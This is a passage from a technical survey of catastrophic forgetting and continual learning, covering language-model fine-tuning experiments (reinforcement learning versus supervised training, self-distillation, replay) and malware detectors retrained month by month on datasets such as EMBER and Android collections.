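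Forgetting and loss of plasticity can also combine. Dohare and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Its performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. The network had forgotten how to walk and could no longer relearn it. Adding continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights kept performance improving for all 50 million steps of training.

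Amii, the Alberta research institute behind the work, also stresses this failure to relearn. The quick relearning in the 1989 arithmetic experiment may therefore not happen in a network that has been updated thousands of times.

### Resetting units can erase old skills

Continual backpropagation measures each unit's usefulness on current data, so it can erase skills that the current data doesn't use. Suppose one unit in a malware detector responds only to one evasion tactic. If that tactic disappears from the training data, the unit outputs zero on every example. Its utility falls to 37% of its former value after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. The algorithm cannot distinguish this unit from a useless one and may reset it.

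*CBPNet* (2025), which combines continual backpropagation with learned prompts, presents the zero outgoing weights as a way to limit damage to earlier knowledge. These weights stop the new unit's random output from disturbing the network, but when the tactic returns, they cannot replace what the old unit contributed. Replay would help by making the old unit active again during training, although its utility would still be low if few examples of the tactic were stored. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term measure of utility that accounts for past usefulness.

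The conflict is clearer when the whole network is reset. *AltNet* notes that performance drops sharply after each of these periodic resets, and that the methods using them rely on a replay buffer to restore the network's skills. A later section covers a direct test of resetting weights in deepfake detectors.

Restoring plasticity also doesn't help when lost plasticity isn't the problem. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that continual backpropagation generally failed to improve on an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm in simulated movement tasks, and suggests that poor retention limited those systems. Because loss of plasticity may not appear over a few tasks, an owner should look for evidence of it before adding resets. One check is to train a fresh network on the same data and see whether it learns the newest task better than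 the retrained one.

Some recent methods avoid resets. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) adjusts an offset in each unit to keep the share of inputs that activate it within a target range. This gave higher accuracy than reset-based methods on two supervised benchmarks. It could still disturb a unit that responds only to a rare tactic, because the method corrects low activation rates. *FIRE* (2026) keeps resets but designs them to balance retention with new learning. For a detector, the decisive test of any such method would be its accuracy on old tactics after hundreds of updates in which they did not appear.

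### Sutton's claim that forgetting is "totally curable"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the continual backpropagation paper, made a much stronger claim in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm and described a two-part cure. The system would learn a separate learning rate for each weight, so that most weights barely moved on any new example. It would also keep generating new units and testing whether they were useful, as continual backpropagation does.

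Published results support the second part as a remedy for loss of plasticity, but they do not show that it cures forgetting. The 2024 paper says that continual backpropagation "does not tackle the forgetting problem". *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021) described forgetting as a severe hindrance that was poorly understood.

Using separate learning rates for different weights could reduce forgetting by protecting important weights, as EWC does. Learned rates might work better than EWC's fixed estimates. But if an old tactic is absent from the data, the weights needed to detect it can change too fast without producing any error. The system would have to infer from earlier experience that those weights should change more slowly. Slowing weight changes would probably also share EWC's weakness when new classes are added.

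Sutton and Javed, who have founded a company to pursue these ideas, describe the combination as work for the next couple of years. Javed adds that developers would have to train models this way from the start, so they could not simply use the method to fix existing ones. The memory bounds of Chen and colleagues also imply that no method with limited memory can prevent forgetting on every possible sequence, though one could still succeed on most real sequences.

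Forgetting is already largely preventable when old data is available, as *TiC-LM* showed using replay over 113 monthly updates. Sutton wants systems that learn from a single stream of experience, and in their slides for *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, he and Dohare describe replay buffers as an admission that deep learning does not work for continual learning. Their criticism is a reason to look for better algorithms, but not a reason for a detector's owner to discard useful old data.

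## Experiments on large language models

Replay is harder for a large language model than for a malware scanner because the original training text is enormous and most developers keep it private. Anyone who *fine-tunes* such a model, training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, usually must work without the old data.

### What fine-tuning can erase

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen 2.5 7B on chemistry questions. Supervised fine-tuning on supplied answers raised the model's accuracy on the new task from 32.1% to 66.2%, but most of its older abilities declined.

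| Older ability (test) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 74.3% | 35.3% |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 65.8% | 54.8% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 47.9% | 36.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.7% | 64.6% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 62.0% | 55.0% |
| Resolving ambiguous references (Winogrande) | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Average | 65.5% | 53.4% |

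The average score fell by 12 points, but the instruction-following score fell by 39. Fine-tuning can also damage the way a model works through problems. When the same researchers trained a reasoning model on medical answers that included no reasoning, its responses became 29% shorter and its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) note in *Retaining by Doing* that fine-tuning often erodes safety training too.

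### Lost access and lost knowledge

A lower score can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it. After Chen, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on number puzzles, its win rate against GPT-4 in a test of conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. The model may still have been able to converse but have answered every request as if it were a number puzzle.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran controlled experiments with synthetic data and found that the first steps of new training can disrupt a model's ability to apply what it knows to an old task, even though the knowledge survives. They call this *spurious forgetting*. Freezing the model's bottom layers substantially improved results in four continual-learning scenarios.

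In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) observed a model losing facts and then partly recovering them. They trained a small language model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. They split the possible answers into two groups, one for the people in set A and the other for the people in set B. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from set B's group. Recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It partly recovered as training continued, although the fine-tuning data included no facts from set A, and then slowly declined again.

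The collapse came from a shift that affected all the old facts in the same way. Suppose the model scores three possible home towns for someone in set A as Boston 6, Chicago 2 and Paris 1, and only Paris belongs to the second group. If early fine-tuning adds 7 to the score of every town in that group, Paris rises to 8 and becomes the model's top choice. But Boston still scores higher than Chicago, so the fact has survived. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline caused by separate changes to individual facts.

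The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals to a fixed size. A large shared shift therefore shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. Once the model has learned such details for the new facts, the shift shrinks those too, so further training reduces the shift.

The same researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters. When the new facts paired invented people with random answers, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. Recall never recovered when the new facts paired real products with their manufacturers. The researchers suggest that the shift stayed useful here because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer.

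In both cases, removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the lost recall, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the strongest direction also made the model less accurate on the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

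Each of these runs was a single update, so they don't show whether hidden knowledge would survive many more updates. An owner who has kept a few old examples can check for spurious forgetting by briefly retraining a copy of the model on some of them and testing it on the rest. Rapid recovery would suggest that much of the old ability was still there. Training for longer on new data is riskier, since performance in the product experiment never recovered.

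### Model size and spare capacity

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained small models on English text and then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Among models with the same loss on English, larger ones forgot less. Among models with six million parameters, those trained longer on English forgot more. Their explanation is that a language model can store only about two to four bits of information per parameter, so a nearly full model must overwrite old information to learn anything new. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers often train them on far more text than their size would suggest, which may make them more prone to forgetting when retrained.

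Greater size did not reduce forgetting in a test of larger, publicly released models. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to teach science questions to versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger versions started with better general abilities, but all three had lost a substantial part of theirs by the time they reached high accuracy on the new task. In Marek and colleagues' tests, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. Most of their models had at most 46 million parameters, so neither study shows what happens in the largest current models.

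### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The main experiments in *RL's Razor* compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning uses GRPO, a common on-policy algorithm. For each question, the program samples a group of answers from the current model and gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. It then adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

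The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B separately on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, which means turning a user's request into the right software command. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new skill and keeping old abilities. With reinforcement learning, old abilities barely changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill only with substantial forgetting, which was worst in maths. The researchers retrained each model only once.

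Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best predictor they found was the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on inputs from the *new* task. The model's owner can measure this without data from earlier tasks.

The researchers tested the relationship most thoroughly on a toy problem. They trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. The network had ten possible outputs, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even digit. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a curve based on each measure.

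| Change between the old and new networks | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the old network's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the new network's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight changes, scaled by importance as in EWC | 0.58 |
| Activity of hidden units | 0.52–0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Supervised and reinforcement learning results fell on the same curve relating forgetting to KL divergence. This is stronger evidence that KL divergence and forgetting are linked than a correlation within one method, where longer training could increase both. In the language models, the curve had an R² of 0.71.

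To test whether the outputs a network learns matter more than the training algorithm, the researchers calculated the always-correct labels closest to the old network's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They could run this test only on the toy problem, which was simple enough for them to calculate these labels exactly.

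On-policy training tends to stay close to the old model because it reinforces answers that the model already gives. Suppose any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. For one such image, the old network gives "4" a probability of 40%, each of the other four even digits 10%, and each odd digit 4%. If the network is trained only on its own correct answers, the probabilities of the even digits grow in proportion, to 50% for "4" and 12.5% for each of the others. The KL divergence of the new outputs from the old ones is log(1/0.8), or 0.22. A supervised dataset might instead label every even image "0". Those labels are also correct, but learning them gives a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

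*RL's Razor* proves that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the correct solution closest to the starting model, under idealised conditions that real networks don't fully meet. In another experiment on the chemistry questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. A method that used another model's wrong answers as negative examples caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from training on the model's own outputs, not from penalising mistakes.

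A malware detector would probably gain less from this effect, which depends on choosing the nearest of several equally correct answers. Each file has only one correct label, malicious or benign.

### Exceptions to the KL law

Chen, Razin and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or number puzzles, then tested them on the other two tasks, as well as on further maths problems and safety. Again, each model received one update. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the larger models. A negative loss means average accuracy on the other tests rose.

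| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

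The researchers first ran GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the old model. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. On-policy data therefore seems to matter more than the penalty.

But KL divergence was a weaker predictor here. Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which means a straight line explains a share of 0.27 of the variation. This share is not directly comparable with the 0.71 in *RL's Razor*, which comes from a fitted curve. The tasks also had very different KL values, often in the hundreds for puzzles but below 50 for general knowledge. Taking logarithms of the published values reduces this difference in scale but raises the correlation only to about 0.62.

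The clearest exceptions come from comparing supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers with supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. In four of six comparisons, the model with the larger KL divergence forgot less. When Qwen 1.5B learned general knowledge, for example, training on the stronger model's answers produced a divergence of 9.2 and a loss of 11.9 points, while training on its own answers produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, but it did not reliably predict which supervised models forgot more.

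Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of a model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting, even though these answers are samples from the distribution that *RL's Razor* identifies as the closest correct one. When Llama 1B learned the puzzles this way, its performance on other tasks fell by 25.3 points and its KL divergence reached 797. Good training data is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if repeated training on it still moves the model a long way.

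Models trained on fresh answers, generated from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, matched or beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the new task with little or no forgetting. This approach needed less computation than sampling at every step. However, in a simulation with two clusters of outputs, one old and one new, on-policy training also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from anything the model already produced.

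### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, but many datasets contain only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues developed a method that learns from such examples while still training on the model's own outputs:

1. The model answers a question without help.
2. A second copy, the teacher, sees the question and an expert's answer. The program calculates how likely the teacher would be to write each token of the first copy's answer, and each possible alternative.
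3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the model's weights. In the tool-use task, showing the original model an expert's answer raised its accuracy from 42% to 100%. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's (a KL divergence of 0.68) than the outputs of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning did (1.26).

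The next table shows accuracy on each new task, then average accuracy on the same six tests of older abilities. "Repair" means supervised fine-tuning followed by on-policy training in which the model learns to imitate the original model on general prompts.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1% / 65.5% | 42.9% / 65.5% | 30.1% / 65.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% / 53.4% | 63.2% / 56.0% | 35.5% / 60.2% |
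| Supervised, then repair | 66.0% / 60.2% | 63.1% / 63.7% | 35.6% / 62.6% |
| Self-distillation | 70.2% / 64.5% | 70.6% / 65.4% | 40.2% / 65.4% |

Models trained with self-distillation learned more and lost at most one point on average. The repair step recovered 45% to 81% of the average loss, so it is useful to an owner who has damaged a model but kept the original.

Forward KL worked best in practice, although the theory behind the method calls for reverse KL. This suggests that training on the model's own outputs matters more than the direction of the divergence.

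The method takes about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3B model, but four points better with a 7B model and seven with a 14B model. It also worked poorly for larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning.

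### Several updates in a row

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also trained one model on their three tasks in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas supervised fine-tuning caused performance on each task to drop as soon as training on the next one began.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, that self-distillation can learn later tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Supervised fine-tuning instead drives the probability of old solutions towards zero if they conflict with the new task.

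A longer experiment had a much worse result. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, and compared GRPO with SDPO. SDPO is a related form of self-distillation from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), in which the teacher sees feedback on the model's own attempt, such as an error message or a correct solution.

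With a fixed teacher, SDPO raised accuracy on competition maths from 32.7% to 56.4% after the first task, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, SDPO's maths score had fallen to 34.4%. Its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%, even though it had trained on tool use one task earlier. With a quickly changing teacher, SDPO's scores fell to near zero after the third task and stayed there. GRPO learned more slowly but finished above the original model in every category.

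Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to SDPO's detailed feedback. GRPO scores a whole answer, while SDPO sets a target for every token. A model trained with SDPO may therefore copy the teacher's wording, formatting and mistakes along with its useful corrections. If the teacher is an average of recent versions of the model, these habits can pass back into the teacher.

The update schedule for the teacher can make this worse. In the fast version, 5% of the teacher's weights come from the current model at every step, so about 40% of the original mixture is gone after ten steps. In a test with maths as the only new task, making one equivalent update every ten steps instead raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 71.8%. A better schedule might prevent some collapses, but the fixed teacher also had losses, so a changing teacher was not the only problem.

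Single updates with SDPO most harmed performance on tasks of intermediate similarity to the training task, as in some of the linear models covered earlier. For example, after training on maths, accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 62.9% to 58.7%. Performance on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved.

These results do not directly contradict those of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, because the methods, models and tasks differed. But three successful updates are weak evidence that self-distillation would still avoid catastrophic forgetting after dozens of updates.

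Small KL divergences, like small increases in the old loss, can also add up over several updates. An owner who uses KL divergence as a warning sign should therefore compare each new version with older versions as well as its immediate predecessor.

### Replaying real and generated text

Language models offer an easy form of generative replay, because they can produce text that resembles their own training data. Marek and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to fine-tuning:

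total loss = loss on new text + λ × (KL divergence from the old model on replayed text)

They trained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. With λ = 10, the penalty gave the least forgetting of the methods they compared. It worked equally well with real web text and with text the old model had generated. In most experiments, the replay batches were a quarter the size of the batches of new data, which limited the extra computation.

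Replay also allowed faster training, because the models could use a high learning rate without the forgetting it would otherwise cause. A low learning rate reduces forgetting, but the model then needs many more steps to learn the new material.

A model trained to follow instructions normally writes only in response to a user's request, which makes it harder to generate text for replay. Marek and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B would write articles, stories and code when given only the marker for the start of a text. They used this output as replay while teaching the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, both with the generated text and with public training data from a different model.

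Training the model to predict the other model's generated text directly, without the KL penalty, caused more forgetting than using no replay. This is probably because the model had to learn another new set of texts, whereas the KL penalty only discouraged changes to its old predictions. Marek and colleagues measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge, so the result does not show that the generated text would preserve instruction-following or safety training.

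Nearly all these experiments involved one update. The exception was a model with two million parameters that learned four simple tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Before each new task, it generated examples of the earlier ones to replay, and it forgot nothing. Without replay, its accuracy on old tasks collapsed. Evidence for replaying real text is much stronger, since that worked over 113 monthly updates in *TiC-LM*. Over many updates, generated examples could also miss rare abilities, as a small replay buffer can.

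Replay also can't increase a model's capacity. When Marek and colleagues applied a strong penalty to small models that had trained for a very long time, the models kept their English but failed to reach the target loss on Spanish.

### Low-rank and sparse updates

Many developers fine-tune language models with *low-rank adapters*, also called LoRA. Training leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, so a rank-8 correction to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly but also removes the new skill.

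Restricting the update with LoRA doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' test on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same low learning rate for every method, so LoRA might have done better with a rate chosen for it. Still, training a small number of weights can change a model's outputs a lot.

Reducing an update after training may work better. Wang and colleagues took the weight changes from SDPO training on maths, kept only the 16 strongest directions of the change in each matrix, and halved their size. Training had lowered average accuracy outside maths by 0.9 points, and the edit reduced this loss to 0.1 points. Accuracy on competition maths fell from 56.4% to 50.2%, still above the original model's 32.7%. The method needs the original model's weights but none of the old data. The researchers tested it after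 a single update.

In its experiments, *RL's Razor* ruled out another theory, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights. The updates only appeared sparse because of rounding. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. When the researchers repeated the training with a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared but performance stayed the same.

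## Malware detectors tested in the order the malware appeared

Malware is a more realistic test of repeated updating than image tests that shuffle pixels or add new classes of photographs. Samples carry dates, so researchers can train a detector on January's files, update it with February's and continue month by month. The changes from month to month are real, and many come from people trying to evade detection.

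A malware detector gets worse quickly if it isn't retrained. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a classifier on one year of Android apps and tested it on later ones. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

Updating a classifier is expensive, though, because more than a billion files can accumulate over its lifetime (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022, *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*). A vendor can retrain on all of them, retrain less often, or drop some of the older samples. Individual malicious files soon become obsolete, but older samples can still be useful because, as Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEED*, malware families and their characteristic patterns persist, evolve and reappear.

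The mix of malware families changes from month to month in EMBER, a public collection of data on about a million Windows programs, most of them from 2018. In *MADAR*, Rahman, Coull and colleagues (2025) counted 913 families in January's files. Only 551 of them appeared in February, alongside 425 new ones. Emotet, however, was among the ten most common families in 11 of the 12 months.

Labeling also constrains retraining. Amalapuram and colleagues estimate that a typical analyst can check about 80 samples a day, so checking the 450,000 new malware samples that AV-TEST observes daily would take more than 5,600 analysts. Antivirus vendors can also take weeks to agree on the label for a new variant. If an early label is wrong, replay keeps training the detector on the mistake, so the *SEED* method adds samples to the replay buffer only after their labels have settled.

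### Eleven methods on Windows and Android malware

Rahman, Wright and Coull tested 11 continual-learning methods on EMBER and on Drebin, the older Android collection. In the test most like a malware scanner's work, a network classified EMBER's programs as malicious or benign and received one update for each month of 2018. In the class-incremental tests, the network identified malware families. It started with 50 families on EMBER and learned five more in each of ten updates, while on Drebin it started with ten and learned two more in each of four updates.

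The table shows accuracy on all tasks seen so far, averaged over the whole sequence. Brain-inspired replay is a form of generative replay that imitates the network's internal features instead of complete inputs.

| Method | EMBER, monthly | EMBER, families | Drebin, families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 93.1% | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| EWC | 92.8% | 8.4% | 46.3% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 93.0% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
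| Learning without Forgetting | 93.2% | 11.9% | 27.8% |
| Generative replay | 93.2% | 26.9% | 55.1% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 93.4% | 26.7% | 58.7% |
| Experience replay | 75.9% | 28.0% | 55.2% |
| A-GEM | 77.5% | 28.0% | 47.8% |
| iCaRL | – | 62.8% | 96.2% |
| Cumulative retraining | 95.9% | 87.7% | 99.0% |

In the monthly test, cumulative retraining scored 2.8 points higher than naive updating, while the best continual-learning method scored only 0.3 points higher. The gap between cumulative retraining and naive updating was much wider when malware families were added. iCaRL closed 95% of that gap on Drebin and 59% on EMBER, but most other methods barely improved on naive updating or did worse.

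The low monthly scores for experience replay and A-GEM are weak evidence against replay. Both methods beat naive updating in most of the image experiments, and later runs in *MADAR* suggest that the researchers implemented or tuned them poorly. In those runs, experience replay scored 80.6% with 1,000 old files but only 70.0% with 400,000, and mixing the same number of randomly chosen old files into each update scored 96.0%. More old data should not make a detector so much worse. Neither method collapsed when Ghiani and colleagues used it to detect Android malware.

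Rahman, Wright and Coull suggest several reasons why methods that work on images fail on malware. EMBER's families overlap heavily and vary in size. Its features describe working programs, so only some combinations of features can occur, and a generator or a weight penalty may not capture those restrictions. Real drift may also be harder to handle than shuffled pixels. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments did not test them separately.

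They also suggest that iCaRL did worse on EMBER because its fixed buffer had to cover 100 families instead of Drebin's 18. In the *MADAR* experiments, increasing the buffer from 100 files to 20,000 raised iCaRL's accuracy on EMBER from 53.9% to 66.8%, still about 20 points below cumulative retraining. Random replay of 20,000 files reached 84.6%, so a small buffer explains only part of iCaRL's shortfall.

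### Replaying part of the archive

Some vendors can store their old files even if they cannot train on all of them every month. So Rahman, Wright and Coull repeated the monthly test, adding a random share of the old files to each update.

| Share of old data replayed | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.5% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 95.4% | 96.4% |

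Cumulative retraining scored half a point higher here than in the main test, possibly because these runs used a different rule for when to stop training. Replaying 1% of the archive beat all the continual-learning methods. By December, that 1% was about 6,000 old files, mixed with nearly 100,000 new ones. Replaying 20% closed 59% of the gap and halved the training effort.

Using 50% of the archive instead of 20% raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, and using all of it added another full point. A vendor that samples its archive loses some accuracy, as in the computing-budget experiments on photographs. The loss may fall mainly on rare families, which a random sample can miss, but average accuracy doesn't measure that.

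### Choosing typical and unusual samples

*MADAR* is a replay method designed for malware. Rahman, Coull and colleagues found that many EMBER families form several scattered clusters instead of one compact group, so files near a family's average would misrepresent it. Their method fills a fixed replay budget as follows:

1. Divide the budget between benign and malicious files, half each for EMBER.
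2. Divide the malicious share among families, either in proportion to their size or equally.
3. Within each family, use an *isolation forest* to find outliers. This algorithm repeatedly splits the files by their features. An unusual file usually ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical file takes many.
4. Fill half of the family's share with outliers and half with typical files. If the family has fewer files than its share, use them all.
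5. Add randomly chosen benign files and train on the mixture together with the new data.

Suppose a family has 1,000 files, of which the algorithm marks 100 as outliers, and its share of the budget is 20 files. The method picks ten of the 100 outliers and ten of the 900 typical files. An outlier has a 10% chance of being picked and a typical file about 1.1%, whereas random sampling would give every file a 2% chance. This should help preserve unusual variants within a family.

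*MADAR* tests its method on EMBER's 12 months of data and on nine years of Android apps, from 2008 to 2016, with one update per year. The table compares random replay with *MADAR*'s method when each family's share of the replayed samples is proportional to its size.

| Files replayed per update | EMBER, random | EMBER, *MADAR* | Android, random | *MADAR*, Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
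| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| 400,000 | 96.0% | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.0% |

Naive updating scored 93.1% on EMBER and 94.4% on Android, while cumulative retraining scored 96.4% and 97.3%. On Android, *MADAR* came within 0.4 points of cumulative retraining using 50,000 training samples instead of 680,000. Random replay did equally well, so the result mainly shows that a detector doesn't need most of its old data in any one update.

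Choosing the replayed files carefully helped more when the network had to identify EMBER's malware families. With 100 replayed files, random replay scored 51.9% and *MADAR* with equal shares scored 66.4%. With 1,000 files the scores were 75.4% and 79.4%, and with 20,000 they were 84.6% and 85.8%, close to the 86.5% from cumulative retraining.

The method saves training time but not storage. It archives every new file and chooses from the whole archive at each update, so the "budget" limits only how many old files the detector trains on. A vendor that must delete old files could not use the method in this form. The method also uses more storage than iCaRL, which discards most old examples, so the comparison between them is unequal.

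The choice in step 2 also matters when a detector has adversaries. Suppose one malicious file in 10,000 belongs to a certain family. If an EMBER update replays 25,000 malicious files, proportional shares would give that family two or three of them, while equal shares among about 2,900 families would give it eight or nine. Equal shares scored slightly lower on average in the monthly test, 95.1% against 95.4% with 50,000 files in total. They might still be the better choice against an attacker who looks for neglected families, but the averages published in *MADAR* do not measure this.

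### Blending old and new weights

Some devices, such as phones, have little room for old samples. *FreeMOCA*, a method from Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026), stores only the previous model. It trains a copy on the new data without restrictions, then blends the two versions layer by layer:

blended weight = (1 − λ) × old weight + λ × new weight

With λ = 0.6, for example, a weight that moved from 1 to 2 ends at 1.6. Layers that changed most get a smaller λ, so they stay closer to the old version. Blending works only if the loss stays low along the straight line between the two models. Asadi and colleagues expect the loss to stay low when each update starts from the previous weights and the data has not changed too much.

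On EMBER's families, *FreeMOCA* scored 66.3%, compared with 22.9% for naive updating and 88.5% for cumulative retraining. It beat 11 other methods, including iCaRL, though *MADAR* was not among them. Forgetting was 0.6 points, so most of the shortfall came from intransigence, the failure to learn new families well. In monthly detection, it scored 93.6%, half a point above naive updating in the earlier EMBER studies, which used a different kind of network.

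### Malware that an update stops catching

An average can also hide individual files that a new version no longer catches. Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, showed this at the security company FireEye with an earlier release of EMBER. Krisiloff trained a decision-tree detector on files dated January to August, ran it on files from September and October, added its mistakes to the training data and retrained it. On files from the last two months of the year, accuracy rose from 99.10% to 99.33%, but the new version made 246 errors that the old one had not made.

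Those negative flips were 0.12% of the test files. The calculation from the first section implies that the retrained detector corrected old errors on about 0.35% of the files, or roughly three for each new error. Most users would welcome that change, but not those exposed to one of the newly missed files.

Ghiani and colleagues call the same problem *security regression* when it affects malware detectors. They updated Android detectors every three months on two collections, ELSA (75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019) and TESSERACT (more than 200,000 apps from 2014 to 2018). They tested each updated detector on held-out apps from the current and earlier periods. Depending on the model and method, up to 3–6% of malware went from caught to missed after an update. A simple linear detector with synaptic intelligence had one of the highest rates, 6.4%.

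The next table gives average results for a small neural network. "Caught" is the share of malware detected, and "newly missed" is the share that the previous version caught but the new one missed.

| Method | ELSA, caught | ELSA, newly missed | TESSERACT, caught | TESSERACT, newly missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive updating | 84.0% | 3.17% | 84.9% | 2.92% |
| Replay of 200 apps | 83.2% | 2.76% | 85.7% | 2.28% |
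| Synaptic intelligence | 83.9% | 3.40% | 85.0% | 2.92% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 84.5% | 1.48% | 84.6% | 1.87% |
| Positive-congruent training | 83.7% | 1.05% | 81.3% | 1.75% |
| The same with replay | 81.9% | 1.00% | 81.4% | 1.33% |
| Cumulative retraining | 87.1% | 1.16% | 92.3% | 0.54% |

Synaptic intelligence did not reduce security regression in these tests. Detectors retrained cumulatively caught the most malware and had few new misses, so keeping the old data improved both measures.

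### Positive-congruent training

Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues devised for image classifiers, tries to reduce negative flips directly. For each training example, it adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × (α + β if the old version was right) × ½ × (squared difference between old and new scores)

Ghiani and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. The penalty for a given change in scores is therefore 1.5 times as large on an example that the old version classified correctly. Suppose the old version scored a file 1 for "benign" and 3 for "malicious", and the new version scores it 2 for both. Half the squared difference is 1, so the penalty is 1.5λ if the file is malicious and λ if it is benign.

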